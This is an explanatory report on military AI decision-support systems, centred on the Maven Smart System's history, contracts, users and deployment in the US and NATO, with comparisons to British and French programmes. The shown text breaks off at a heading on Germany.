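# Military AI decision-support systems: the Maven Smart System and the machine analysis of large document sets

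## What military decision-support systems are and how Project Maven began

A military decision-support system is software that gathers and analyses information and offers assessments or recommendations, leaving the decision to a person. Armed forces use such systems to plan transport, track friendly and enemy units, estimate how many civilians an attack might kill, and propose targets. The best documented is the Maven Smart System, a data, analysis and command platform made by the American company Palantir. The US military uses it, and NATO's operational headquarters has a separate version. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) began in 2017 to apply machine learning to intelligence, at first to drone video.

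### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Some decision-support software only organises information, for instance by plotting every known ship on a map. Other software makes predictions. Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme, reportedly scored mobile phone users in Pakistan by how closely their calls and travel resembled those of couriers for terrorist groups. A third kind recommends actions, such as which weapon to use against which target. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, classify software by these functions and add that one product often has several of them. They use the word "support" because it is the common term, but they are uneasy that it presumes the software helps.

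The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack a target with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has chosen. The Congressional Research Service notes that the distinction depends on who picks the target and hardly at all on how sophisticated the technology is. An air-defence system that runs on simple fixed rules can therefore be an autonomous weapon, while a decision-support system that uses machine learning extensively is not one as long as a human decides, even if its output goes to a weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes the same distinction.

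A strike in Ukraine illustrates the difference between autonomous weapons and decision support. In July 2026, Russian operators directed a drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and its onboard software then apparently chose what to hit, probably propane tanks. Three civilians died, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), which draws on a New York Times investigation. If an operator had chosen the tanks, the drone would have been a semi-autonomous weapon. The same recognition software would have been decision support had it run on a headquarters computer and marked tanks for an officer to consider.

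The Pentagon directive applies only to weapons, so a headquarters platform that proposes targets is not subject to its requirements for realistic testing or for senior approval of certain autonomous weapons. Separate software that cues possible targets to an operator and ranks the chosen ones appears to fall outside the directive, even though the directive lists both as functions a semi-autonomous weapon may perform.

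In April 2026 the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the text. Their story, which NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, describes a planned move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. A Pentagon official told them that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In June the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive on autonomy. One complaint in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* is that the existing categories have no clear place for AI agents that plan and carry out several steps on their own.

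Any definition that rests on a human decision is also weak because it sets no minimum for how much thought goes into that decision. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that someone might launch an attack based on the software's output alone and become a "human rubber stamp". The software would still meet the definition of decision support in that case.

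### From raw data to a strike

Militaries organise intelligence work as a cycle. The US version, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) takes from joint doctrine, has six parts: planning and direction, collection, processing and exploitation, analysis and production, dissemination and integration, and evaluation. In the collection stage, for example, a drone might film a road at night. In processing, someone turns the signal into usable video and marks the lorries in it. In analysis, an analyst compares the film with last week's and with an intercepted phone call, and concludes that the lorries supply a rocket unit. Dissemination is getting that conclusion to the brigade that asked for it. The vocabulary differs between countries. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations*, "processing" also covers the analyst's judgement.

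The analyst in this example combined film with an intercepted call. Intelligence staffs call this all-source analysis, which means answering a question with every kind of material available, including imagery, intercepts, reports from human sources and public information. Much of that material is text. Command and control is the commander's authority to direct forces, together with the staff, communications and procedures used to send orders and receive information back.

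The targeting process joins the two. It consists of finding a possible target, identifying it, checking the intelligence behind it (target vetting), choosing a weapon, approving the strike, carrying it out and assessing the result. The military also calls this the "kill chain". The detailed American rules are hard to consult because the only public edition of the joint targeting doctrine dates from 2018. Most of the work comes before anyone considers firing. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. If that is roughly right, software that "only" helps with intelligence may still be closely involved in a strike.

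The US military has long collected more surveillance data than its analysts can review. By 2019, its drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video, which would take one person about 2,000 years to watch at 2,000 working hours a year. Allen (2017, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) reported that a team working around the clock could exploit only a fraction of the data from a single drone. Analysts counted cars and people on a screen and typed the totals into PowerPoint or Excel, and nobody ever looked at most of the remaining data. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Project Maven, told a conference that adding another 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible (*Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude*, Trajectory Magazine, 2017).

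### The software

Decision-support software long predates the current interest in AI. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates it to the 1970s, when it relied on decision trees, which are chains of if-then questions that specialists wrote by hand. A simple example of such software is a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always gives the same output, and anyone who doubts the answer can check the formula.

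In machine learning, developers give a program many examples instead of writing rules for it, and the program adjusts its internal values until its outputs fit the examples. This can automate tasks for which nobody could write adequate rules, such as recognising a lorry from above at any angle and in any light. However, users may be unable to find out why the program gave a particular answer. The ICRC also raises a specifically military problem, which is that the enemy adapts, so examples from before a war may soon stop resembling wartime conditions.

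Three kinds of software matter most in systems like Maven. Data integration converts records from separate databases into a shared format and links those that refer to the same person, place or object. Computer vision finds objects in new images, using a neural network trained on images in which people marked and named similar objects. A large language model is trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, and by predicting repeatedly it can answer questions and summarise, translate and draft text.

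Commercial products combine vision and language models. Palantir's MetaConstellation, which is related to the Maven Smart System, takes in feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship transponders and social media. Vision models track objects in the images while language software extracts names, places and intentions from the text. Palantir says users can set rules that trigger an alert and ask questions in plain English. A vision model that misses a tank and a language model that garbles a report fail for different reasons and need different tests, so it makes little sense to ask how accurate "the AI" in such a product is. The title of Wood and colleagues' paper makes roughly this point.

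### Project Maven from 2017 to 2023

On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven by signing the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He first gave the team the narrow task of providing software to detect and classify objects in drone video, and to alert analysts to them, for the campaign against the Islamic State. The team was to fit this software into existing programmes in 90-day sprints. If that worked, it would move on to other areas of intelligence.

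Project Maven's narrow scope was deliberate. Allen wrote that outside experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a problem that had plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. Counting cars seemed to meet these criteria. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, spoke that summer of 38 classes of objects and hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* quotes him as saying, "AI will not be selecting a target [in combat] … any time soon."

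Cukor also described an algorithm as about 75 lines of Python inside a larger container, which suggests that much of the labour went into preparing the data. People had to label more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and the team wanted a million by the end of January 2018. It needed that many because the same vehicle looks different from another altitude or angle, at another resolution, or in a crowd. The Pentagon's existing cloud was no use for training neural networks, so the team built its own computing clusters. It gave early versions of the algorithms to drone analysts and revised them in response to feedback. In early December 2017, a little over six months after the project received its funding, the first algorithms went to analysts supporting real missions, at a cost of about $70 million. Allen called this a "frankly incredible success" and reported strong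 praise from users, but he gave no error rates.

The software was soon used for more than low-stakes counting. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to describe the American raid on the Islamic State's leader in Syria in October 2019. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The formal roles were the same as in 2017, with the software finding an object and a person deciding what to do, but a detection now led to a strike within moments.

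By then the suppliers had changed. The Pentagon had wanted computer vision researchers, who mostly worked for large technology companies rather than traditional defence contractors, and Google had joined the project. After its employees protested in 2018, Google did not renew the contract, and Palantir stepped in. Palantir mainly contributed data integration and a way to display the results. The Maven Smart System combined separate feeds of satellite images, drone video, infrared and location data in one interface. Yellow boxes marked potential targets, and blue ones marked areas such as no-strike zones. An officer could now go from a detection to a decision about it in the same program, which made what had been an aid for video analysts into a command platform.

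Maven gradually expanded to include text. Work's memo had allowed for this, and in 2017 Allen listed document analysis among Maven's likely successors. By 2022 the programme also covered captured enemy material and publicly available information, and the platform began using language models later. In 2022 the Pentagon announced that it would move most of Maven to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office kept some of the management. In November 2023 the NGA's part became a program of record, a defence programme with its own line in the multi-year budget.

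### What the public record is good for

Nearly everything known about these systems comes from people with a stake in them. Official statements and documents are reliable on dates, purposes, budgets and formal rules, because officials are held accountable for these details, but they are weak evidence of how well the systems perform. While director of the NGA, Frank Whitworth said that its models met or exceeded human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. To check that claim, an outsider would need to know which images the agency used, which analysts it compared the models with, and how often the models and the analysts were wrong.

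A vendor's demonstration is decent evidence that a function exists and of how a user operates it, but it cannot prove that soldiers use the function on a classified network or that it works with bad data. Sales claims are even less reliable. Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, said that the company's software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, but there are no public data to test this. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without further scrutiny, so press coverage is not necessarily independent evidence.

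Leaks and investigative reporting are the best source for what officials prefer not to announce. Skynet became public through leaked slides, and reporters obtained the text of the 2026 targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon had not released. But these sources show only fragments. A slide may describe a plan that nobody carried out, and a former insider remembers his own part best. Court papers are useful for contract terms and for who told whom what, because false statements to a court carry penalties, though each side includes only what helps its case.

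Few independent studies exist, and the careful ones state their limits openly. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not verify the accounts they collected, and they advise against firm statements about which technique a system uses or at which step of an operation it played a role. Wood and colleagues say they had to make educated guesses where secrecy left no alternative. Experiments on comparable software can measure error rates under known conditions, but those conditions seldom match a headquarters at war. Evidence about the strikes themselves is even more limited. The number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms assisted remains classified, as Shabibi points out, so a researcher can compare civilian deaths before and after the software arrived but cannot tell which of them it played any part in.

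## Where the Maven Smart System is used in the United States and NATO

Every US combatant command uses the Maven Smart System (MSS), according to Manson's 2026 Bloomberg article, *Pentagon to push AI battlefield integration with focus on Maven*. These commands are the headquarters that run American military operations in a region, such as Europe, or across a function, such as transport. The Joint Staff, the Marine Corps and the National Guard Bureau also use MSS, and NATO's Allied Command Operations has had its own version since 2025. Spending is the easiest part of the system's US growth to track, because the Pentagon publishes its contract awards.

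### American contracts

In May 2024 the Army, with funding from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), gave Palantir a five-year contract for MSS worth up to $480 million. The government pays only for the orders it places. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists the award as sole source, meaning the Army dealt with Palantir alone. The contract followed a prototype agreement with the company. Palantir executives said at the time that the work would begin with Central Command, which covers the Middle East, and the European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation commands.

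A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million to $1.275 billion, which most reports round to $1.3 billion. In DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025), one defence official said that the combatant commands were already using MSS more to direct operations, while an Army official said that the increase was meant to cover expected demand and that "No acquisition decisions have been made." By September 2025 orders had reached about $329 million, roughly a quarter of the ceiling. Defense Daily lists a separate $99.8 million contract for user licences, software support and hardware.

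Some of the larger figures in the press don't measure Maven's cost. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) puts the investment in Maven at $13 billion. That figure seems to come from the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon budgeted for all AI and autonomy in fiscal year 2026, most of it for uncrewed aircraft. Another common figure, $10 billion, is the ceiling of an Army agreement that merged 75 Palantir contracts. The Pentagon is now moving its MSS contracts into that agreement, so outsiders may find it harder to tell what Maven costs.

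### Program of record

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo ordering officials to make MSS a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. The memo concerns Palantir's platform. The NGA's part of Maven, which includes the models that detect objects in images, has been a program of record since 2023. It is not entirely clear how the two programmes now relate. *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that when DefenseScoop asked the NGA how the new transition differed from the old one, the agency referred the question to the Pentagon, which declined to answer.

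Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that program-of-record status does more than secure a budget line, because the armed services rarely organise training and maintenance for a system until it has that status. She also worried that the formalities could slow MSS down. In her view, it grew so fast partly because it had very little structure around it.

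Feinberg wrote that the change would also ensure rigorous testing and clear accountability. That is a promise about future management, and the designation does not show that MSS has already passed such tests. It also leaves open what the platform is for. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that a system for sharing intelligence and showing the situation is "fundamentally different" from one for commanding forces, and wanted to see how far the Pentagon would push MSS towards command.

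It is doubtful whether the Pentagon met its deadline. Feinberg gave officials almost two dozen tasks to finish by the end of September, including moving the administration of MSS from the NGA to the CDAO. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), he also let the research and engineering office change the dates if a task threatened to disrupt service to users. On 22 September, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the transition as something Feinberg had directed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced its completion since then.

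DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026 on the budget programme that now covers joint command software. The Pentagon asked for more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027 and plans to request at least $1.9 billion in each of the following four years. Officials attributed the increase to the move to a program of record. More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request would go towards wider access to MSS, according to PubK's summary of the same reporting. The $2.3 billion figure that also circulates includes the Joint Fires Network, a separate battle management platform.

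These 2027 figures are all requests. In November 2026 the US government was running on a stopgap funding law due to expire on 11 December, and the annual defence policy bill had not passed the Senate, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Stopgap laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending. Officials could therefore finish every task in Feinberg's memo without getting the budget that was supposed to come with the new status.

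### User numbers

Before 2024, MSS had hundreds of users. The CDAO issued contracts that year to raise the number to thousands, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*. In May 2025, Frank Whitworth, director of the NGA, counted more than 20,000 active users, over twice as many as in January. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said about 50,000 people were using Maven in January 2026 and over 100,000 by 22 September. He linked the latest growth to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in early 2026.

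These figures imply that the number of users doubled about every six months until January 2026 and took up to eight months to double after that. Palantir similarly says that users doubled every six months for more than two years, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

The officials may not all have been counting the same people, though. Whitworth's figure covered more than 35 software tools across the services and commands, so it may include analysts who saw Maven's detections in some other program. Mazol did not say how often his 100,000 people log in. The Pentagon has not published how many of them open MSS every day and how many have an account that they used once in a training course.

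The commands say little about how they use MSS. DefenseScoop asked all eleven whether the change of status might disrupt their work, and most declined to comment or referred the question to the Pentagon. Northern Command expected no disruption and hoped to use MSS more widely for homeland defence. Transportation Command had no concerns and called MSS one of several tools it uses, a more modest description than the Pentagon's leaders tend to give.

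### The Marine Corps

A force can announce access to a system well before most of its members have it. In a press release of 10 September 2025, the Marine Corps (2025) said that a new licence gave all Marines access to MSS, from tactical units to the supporting establishment. But the licensing message it sent to its own units limited accounts to named commands, and only on SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret information. The Marine Corps began the purchase after I Marine Expeditionary Force, one of its large field formations, filed an urgent request.

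About a year later, an agreement dated 1 October 2026 let personnel in any Marine command, including the reserves, get an account on any network they have permission to use, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). About 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before an August training summit, a small minority of a service with roughly 170,000 people on active duty.

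Since 7 July 2026, the Marine Corps has required every unit to file its operational situation reports through the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), an app inside MSS. Units could previously choose whether to use MSS for this work. A situation report is a short account, sent up the chain of command, of what a unit is doing and what condition it is in. ODIN also replaces the manual process for after-action reviews, according to C4ISRNET's *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026).

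People therefore use Maven to write military records as well as to look them up. Probasco thinks Maven is growing because people like it, which may well be true of the early users. But Marines who file reports through ODIN are ordered to do so, so growth in use doesn't necessarily show that people like the system.

### What American users do with it

MSS is best known for its use in selecting targets and matching them with weapons. Manson reported that American forces used it widely in the war with Iran. Much less is publicly known about its use on text.

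In June 2026 Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, stated in a court case that MSS users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reported that Stanley put the daily total at about 1.5 billion words, or up to 6 million pages. The number of different pages is lower, because the same page can be counted many times. If fifty officers ask questions about the same 100-page file, the model may have to process it fifty times, and its answers normally count towards the total as well.

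The Justice Department filed Stanley's statement to help defeat a pollution lawsuit over a power plant belonging to xAI, whose Grok model runs inside MSS. Stanley therefore had a reason to stress how much the military needs the product. He said that it supports targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment, but did not describe how anyone uses it for these purposes.

Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, has been more specific. Its chief data and AI officer described its work during Epic Fury in a DefenseScoop interview published on 4 November 2026 and summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). For the first time, data scientists and engineers sat beside uniformed staff in the command's operations centre. The staff brought them problems, and the engineers had 24 hours to produce a first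 working version of a tool. They built about 33 tools in two weeks and connected them all to MSS.

One of the tools gathered incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect transport, such as reports that a country was restricting the use of its bases or airspace. Another summarised the previous day's aircraft movements and cargo flows for the commander in about 15 seconds. The official said this used to take four or five people several hours. Others combined data on munitions use to anticipate demand, and filled gaps in the data on fuel and on the condition of aircraft and watercraft. It is unclear whether they filled them with records from other databases or with estimates, a difference that would matter for flight planning.

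The official said about half of the tools are still in use. This is more informative than the number built, because people would probably have stopped using a tool they did not find useful once the rush was over. But the figures all come from one official, and The Vanguard USA found no second report of them. There is also no public information on how often the cable tool missed a restriction. A missed restriction would be the serious error here, because an aircraft might set off for an airfield it could not use.

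In September 2026 Stanley said that MSS was spreading beyond intelligence into logistics, supply chains, budgeting data and readiness (whether units have the people and equipment they need to deploy). He also mentioned modelling and simulation, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) also reports his remark that the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Two weeks later, however, he told the DefenseTalks conference that the Pentagon was very good at tactical uses but not yet at connecting its supply chain and logistics data. The logistics and budgeting uses are therefore probably still at an early stage outside Transportation Command.

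Other functions are known only from plans or from the vendor. Tom's Hardware reported in March 2026 that Whitworth expected Maven to begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June. He said that no people would be involved in preparing or distributing these reports, and that the NGA wanted to use the method for more than targeting. No public account confirms that this began on time. Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes a tool called Maven Threads for analysing documents that users upload. It also describes a feature that uses a language model to search the disclosure rules and help staff work out which intelligence they may share with allies.

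### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon runs a separate portal, GenAI.mil, for general work with language models. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini cleared for unclassified material, including sensitive material that the government controls but does not classify. According to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, the Pentagon later added xAI's Grok for Government and OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

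GenAI.mil is meant mostly for ordinary office work. The Pentagon describes ChatGPT Mil as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work" in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and says it can serve more than three million personnel. That is about thirty times the number of Maven users, but it is a measure of capacity rather than actual use. The CDAO is also moving GAMECHANGER, its search tool for policy documents, onto GenAI.mil.

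The Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* lists MSS and GenAI.mil as separate platforms. People use both for planning and logistics, and the main difference is in the data. GenAI.mil users typically give a chatbot a file or a question, while a language model in MSS can work with operational records the platform has already joined together, including secret and top-secret ones. An officer would use GenAI.mil to summarize a travel regulation but would need a classified system such as MSS to summarize the day's intercepts. A claim about how many people in the Pentagon "use AI" may well refer to GenAI.mil rather than Maven.

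### NATO's purchase

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which supplies the alliance's technology, bought NATO's version, MSS NATO, on 25 March 2025. It bought the system for Allied Command Operations, which commands NATO's military operations from its headquarters, SHAPE, in Mons, Belgium. NCIA said in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) that the purchase took only six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history. Breaking Defense noted that NATO did not disclose the price.

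Six months is quick for an alliance whose members have struggled for decades with incompatible radios and fuel nozzles. It also means that NATO chose the system before its headquarters had tried it in a major exercise. The agency named broad tasks in its announcement: targeting, planning, battlefield awareness, combining intelligence and speeding up decisions. Breaking Defense gave more concrete examples. Staff officers can use the software to look up a friendly unit's supplies, targeting data on a possible enemy, or social media reports of local unrest, and compare them without searching several databases. These examples describe the platform in general, which the American commands had been using for longer than NATO.

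### Exercises and rollout

Allied Command Operations first used MSS NATO in the exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE in May 2025, about two months after the purchase. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the Maven task force at SHAPE, said that the first real test would be STEADFAST DUEL later that year (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System*, 2025). STEADFAST DUEL was much more demanding because it was the first exercise to train all three of NATO's joint force commands, at Brunssum, Naples and Norfolk, at the same time.

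More than 100 people attended preparatory training in Stavanger, Norway, that August, with separate courses for general users and developers. Palantir's developers also helped the Joint Warfare Centre and the Brunssum headquarters prepare scenarios for STEADFAST DUEL. This is a sensible way to get new software working in time, but it weakens the exercise as a test because the supplier helped prepare the scenarios in which its own product would be used.

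By March 2026 NATO had installed the system at SHAPE and at Brunssum in the Netherlands. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander at Norfolk, said his headquarters would begin to receive it in April or May. He was restrained about its benefits, saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*). He also urged care over how the system takes in and gives out data. The rollout was still incomplete in August 2026, when NATO spoke of further implementation across Allied Command Operations' subordinate headquarters.

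The clearest description so far of a task given to MSS NATO comes from the exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026. Major General Ruprecht von Butler, who commands the Joint Warfare Centre, said that his staff had tested the system for automating "scripting and opposition forces responses". The software helped to write the events of the exercise and to work out how the simulated enemy would react. The people who run an exercise do this work, and it requires less accuracy than helping a headquarters understand a real enemy, because a scripted event only has to be plausible.

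National forces do not get MSS through NATO's purchase. Poland signed its own contract on 27 November 2026, worth about $300 million over five years according to Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026). *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) also reported the deal.

### Technical capability and accreditation

MSS NATO reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, reports that the acting chief operating officer of the NCIA wrote to SHAPE four days later that the system met this standard and all of Allied Command Operations' requirements. The announcement is good evidence that NATO has a working installation with the functions it ordered, but weaker evidence of the system's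 quality, because the agency that bought the system also certified it and the announcement contains no requirements, test results or error rates.

The word "technical" may matter. In 2025 the Joint Warfare Centre described STEADFAST DUEL as a step towards "full operational capability", which in military usage normally covers trained people and working procedures as well as equipment. NATO has not said whether the two terms mean the same thing. If they differ, the letter of June 2026 certified the software but not the readiness of headquarters staff to use it well.

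The NATO Security Accreditation Board separately gave MSS NATO full security accreditation, which is formal approval to run on the alliance's classified network. Accreditation concerns matters like who can access the data and how well the system resists intrusion, so an accredited system can still summarise a report wrongly. Colonel David said the decision authorised the use of MSS NATO for everything, "including exercises, missions, and activities". NATO can therefore use the system in real operations, but it has not described a mission in which it did so.

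### Reported tasks

The table lists the main tasks that users, officials and Palantir have named. "Operations" means that an official or reporter described the tool's use during a military operation, whether or not its results were correct.

| Where | Task | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US combatant commands | Selecting targets and matching them with weapons | Operations | Manson |
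| US Transportation Command | Summarising State Department cables and the previous day's movements | Operations, from one official | The Vanguard USA |
| US Transportation Command | Anticipating demand for munitions; filling gaps in fuel and maintenance data | Operations, from one official | The Vanguard USA |
| US Marine Corps | Situation reports and after-action reviews | Standing order since July 2026 | C4ISRNET |
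| US top-secret network | Language-model support for intelligence, readiness and recruitment | Official statement in court, without examples | C4ISRNET |
| Pentagon | Supply chains, budgeting data, modelling and simulation | Announcement | ExecutiveGov |
| NGA | Intelligence reports that no person prepares | Announcement | Tom's Hardware |
| US users generally | Analysing uploaded documents; checking what staff may share with allies | Palantir's documentation | CSIS |
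| NATO Joint Warfare Centre | Writing exercise events and simulating enemy responses | Exercise | NATO's Joint Warfare Centre |
| NATO Allied Command Operations | Combining intelligence, targeting and planning | Announcement; exercises, without detail | NCIA |

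## Comparable systems in other national militaries

Poland has followed NATO in buying the Maven Smart System. Britain, France and Germany are developing or testing other systems for their national forces, although Britain also pays Palantir for data analysis. Ukraine and Israel have used decision-support software in war for years. China's armed forces are researching and buying language models for intelligence work, but outsiders know little about what they use.

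### United Kingdom

The British Army's main system is ASGARD, which processes battlefield data, helps commanders find targets and coordinates attacks on them. It is part of the Digital Targeting Web, a wider plan to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed forces. According to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, the government pledged more than £1 billion to the web in 2025. The Ministry of Defence has also described ASGARD as having more than £1 billion behind it, but this is probably not a separate sum.

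In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will work on ASGARD over four years, including the military AI firms Anduril and Helsing and the older defence contractor QinetiQ, as well as Oracle and Deloitte. The contract framework covers only the "decide" step between sensing and striking, so most of this work is decision support in the sense used here, although Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* describes the companies' products as autonomous targeting systems. Some suppliers work on more than one step. Helsing contributes both its Altra targeting software and its HX-2 strike drone, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing involved in British Army’s ASGARD project to improve targeting*.

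So far the army has used ASGARD in trials and exercises. In May 2026 it directed units in Estonia from a headquarters it had set up in a London Underground station beneath Trafalgar Square. The headquarters handled about 10 terabytes of data a day, which the army compared to almost three months of high-definition Netflix. West (2026) reports in *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network* that a ground robot made by ARX Robotics fed targets into ASGARD during an exercise in Kenya in November 2026.

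General Roly Walker, the head of the army, made the best-known claim about ASGARD at a conference in June 2026. He said that a corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers, could now complete a planning cycle in one hour instead of 72. He also said that it could strike ten times as many targets in a day, according to InternetUA's *Танк проти коня* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. Walker is well placed to know how long the planning took, but he didn't say how the one-hour plans compared with the old ones, and a staff can always plan faster by considering fewer options. ARX's claim that its robot brings a tenfold increase in speed has the same problem, and ARX sells the robot.

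RUSI's assessment is more useful because it also covers what is missing. RUSI finds that the Digital Targeting Web has strong foundations, but recommends that the ministry publish the technical standards suppliers must meet, fill gaps in digital skills and test the connections at realistic scale. The government had promised a basic working version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027.

Britain's agreement with Palantir is separate from ASGARD. In January 2026 the ministry signed a contract worth about $330 million for licences and support, continuing its use of the company's software. ZDNet Korea's *英 국방부, 팔란티어와 4천700억 계약 체결…'실시간 AI 전장 체계' 구축* reports that the software supports strategic, tactical and live operational decisions at several levels of classification and must work with allied systems. This is good evidence that the ministry bought the software and continues to use it, but it doesn't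 show which decisions officers make with it.

Adarga, a company that makes text-analysis software, is the clearest British example of document analysis, but the evidence for it is the weakest of the British cases. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) mentions that Britain has tried the company's tools for combining intelligence from several sources. The paper cites Adarga itself for this, so even the claim that a trial took place depends on the company's own account.

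### France

France has had a military intelligence data platform, ARTEMIS.IA, for longer than NATO has had Maven. The French defence procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement, placed the first order for it on 24 June 2022 with Athea, a joint venture of Atos and Thales, according to the agency's *Le ministère des Armées lance la réalisation du projet ARTEMIS.IA* (2022). The platform gathers satellite images, electromagnetic intercepts, maps and other data in one place. France's military intelligence directorate has operated it since 2023, according to Boursorama's *IA de défense*.

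Analysts use ARTEMIS.IA through an application called Escrim, to which a small team adds AI modules. The ministry's magazine, Esprit défense, profiled the head of that team, then aged 25, in its autumn 2024 article *Derrière l'IA, des hommes*. He recalls that during his first assignments, colleagues brought him hard drives from operations abroad with tens of terabytes of photos, videos and other files, and he used AI to find what the deployed forces needed before the deadline. The article is useful for its description of the task, which is to sort captured material before a human analyst looks at it, but a ministry magazine was unlikely to report that the software had missed something. He and his former superior stressed that the analyst remains central.

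For text, the ministry has a more general tool, GenIAl.intradef, which answers questions, summarises and translates documents, transcribes audio and extracts text from images. Civilian and military staff have been getting access to it since early 2025. The ministry developed the tool itself, tested it for several months and adapted one of its language models to military vocabulary (ministère des Armées, 2025). The ministry presents it as help with everyday work, which makes it closer to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil than to Maven.

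The ministry then turned to Mistral, France's leading developer of language models. Their three-year agreement took effect in December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. It lets the armed forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on French infrastructure. Lautier's *Mistral AI signe un accord avec le ministère des Armées* lists transcription, translation, document analysis and summaries of operational reports among the planned tasks. KultureGeek, in *Le français Mistral AI signe avec le ministère des Armées*, expects administrative uses to come first, followed by military ones such as helping analysts tell warships from merchant ships by their sound. The agreement is well documented, but it only permits use of the models, and none of these accounts describes a unit that relies on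 them in an operation.

Arcadia, France's planned counterpart to Maven, is further from deployment. It would add command applications to ARTEMIS.IA and a military cloud. Small servers in ships and vehicles would keep working when jamming cuts the connection. The ministry plans to start deployment at the end of 2027 with messaging and file sharing, and to add logistics and targeting later. In October 2026, Thales, the Danish company Systematic and the French company ChapsVision were competing for the work, according to La Lettre's *Patrice Caine joue son va-tout pour capter les milliards du programme anti-Palantir* (2026). NATO had scheduled a first interoperability test between Arcadia and Maven for 27 October, during an exercise in Latvia.

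### Germany

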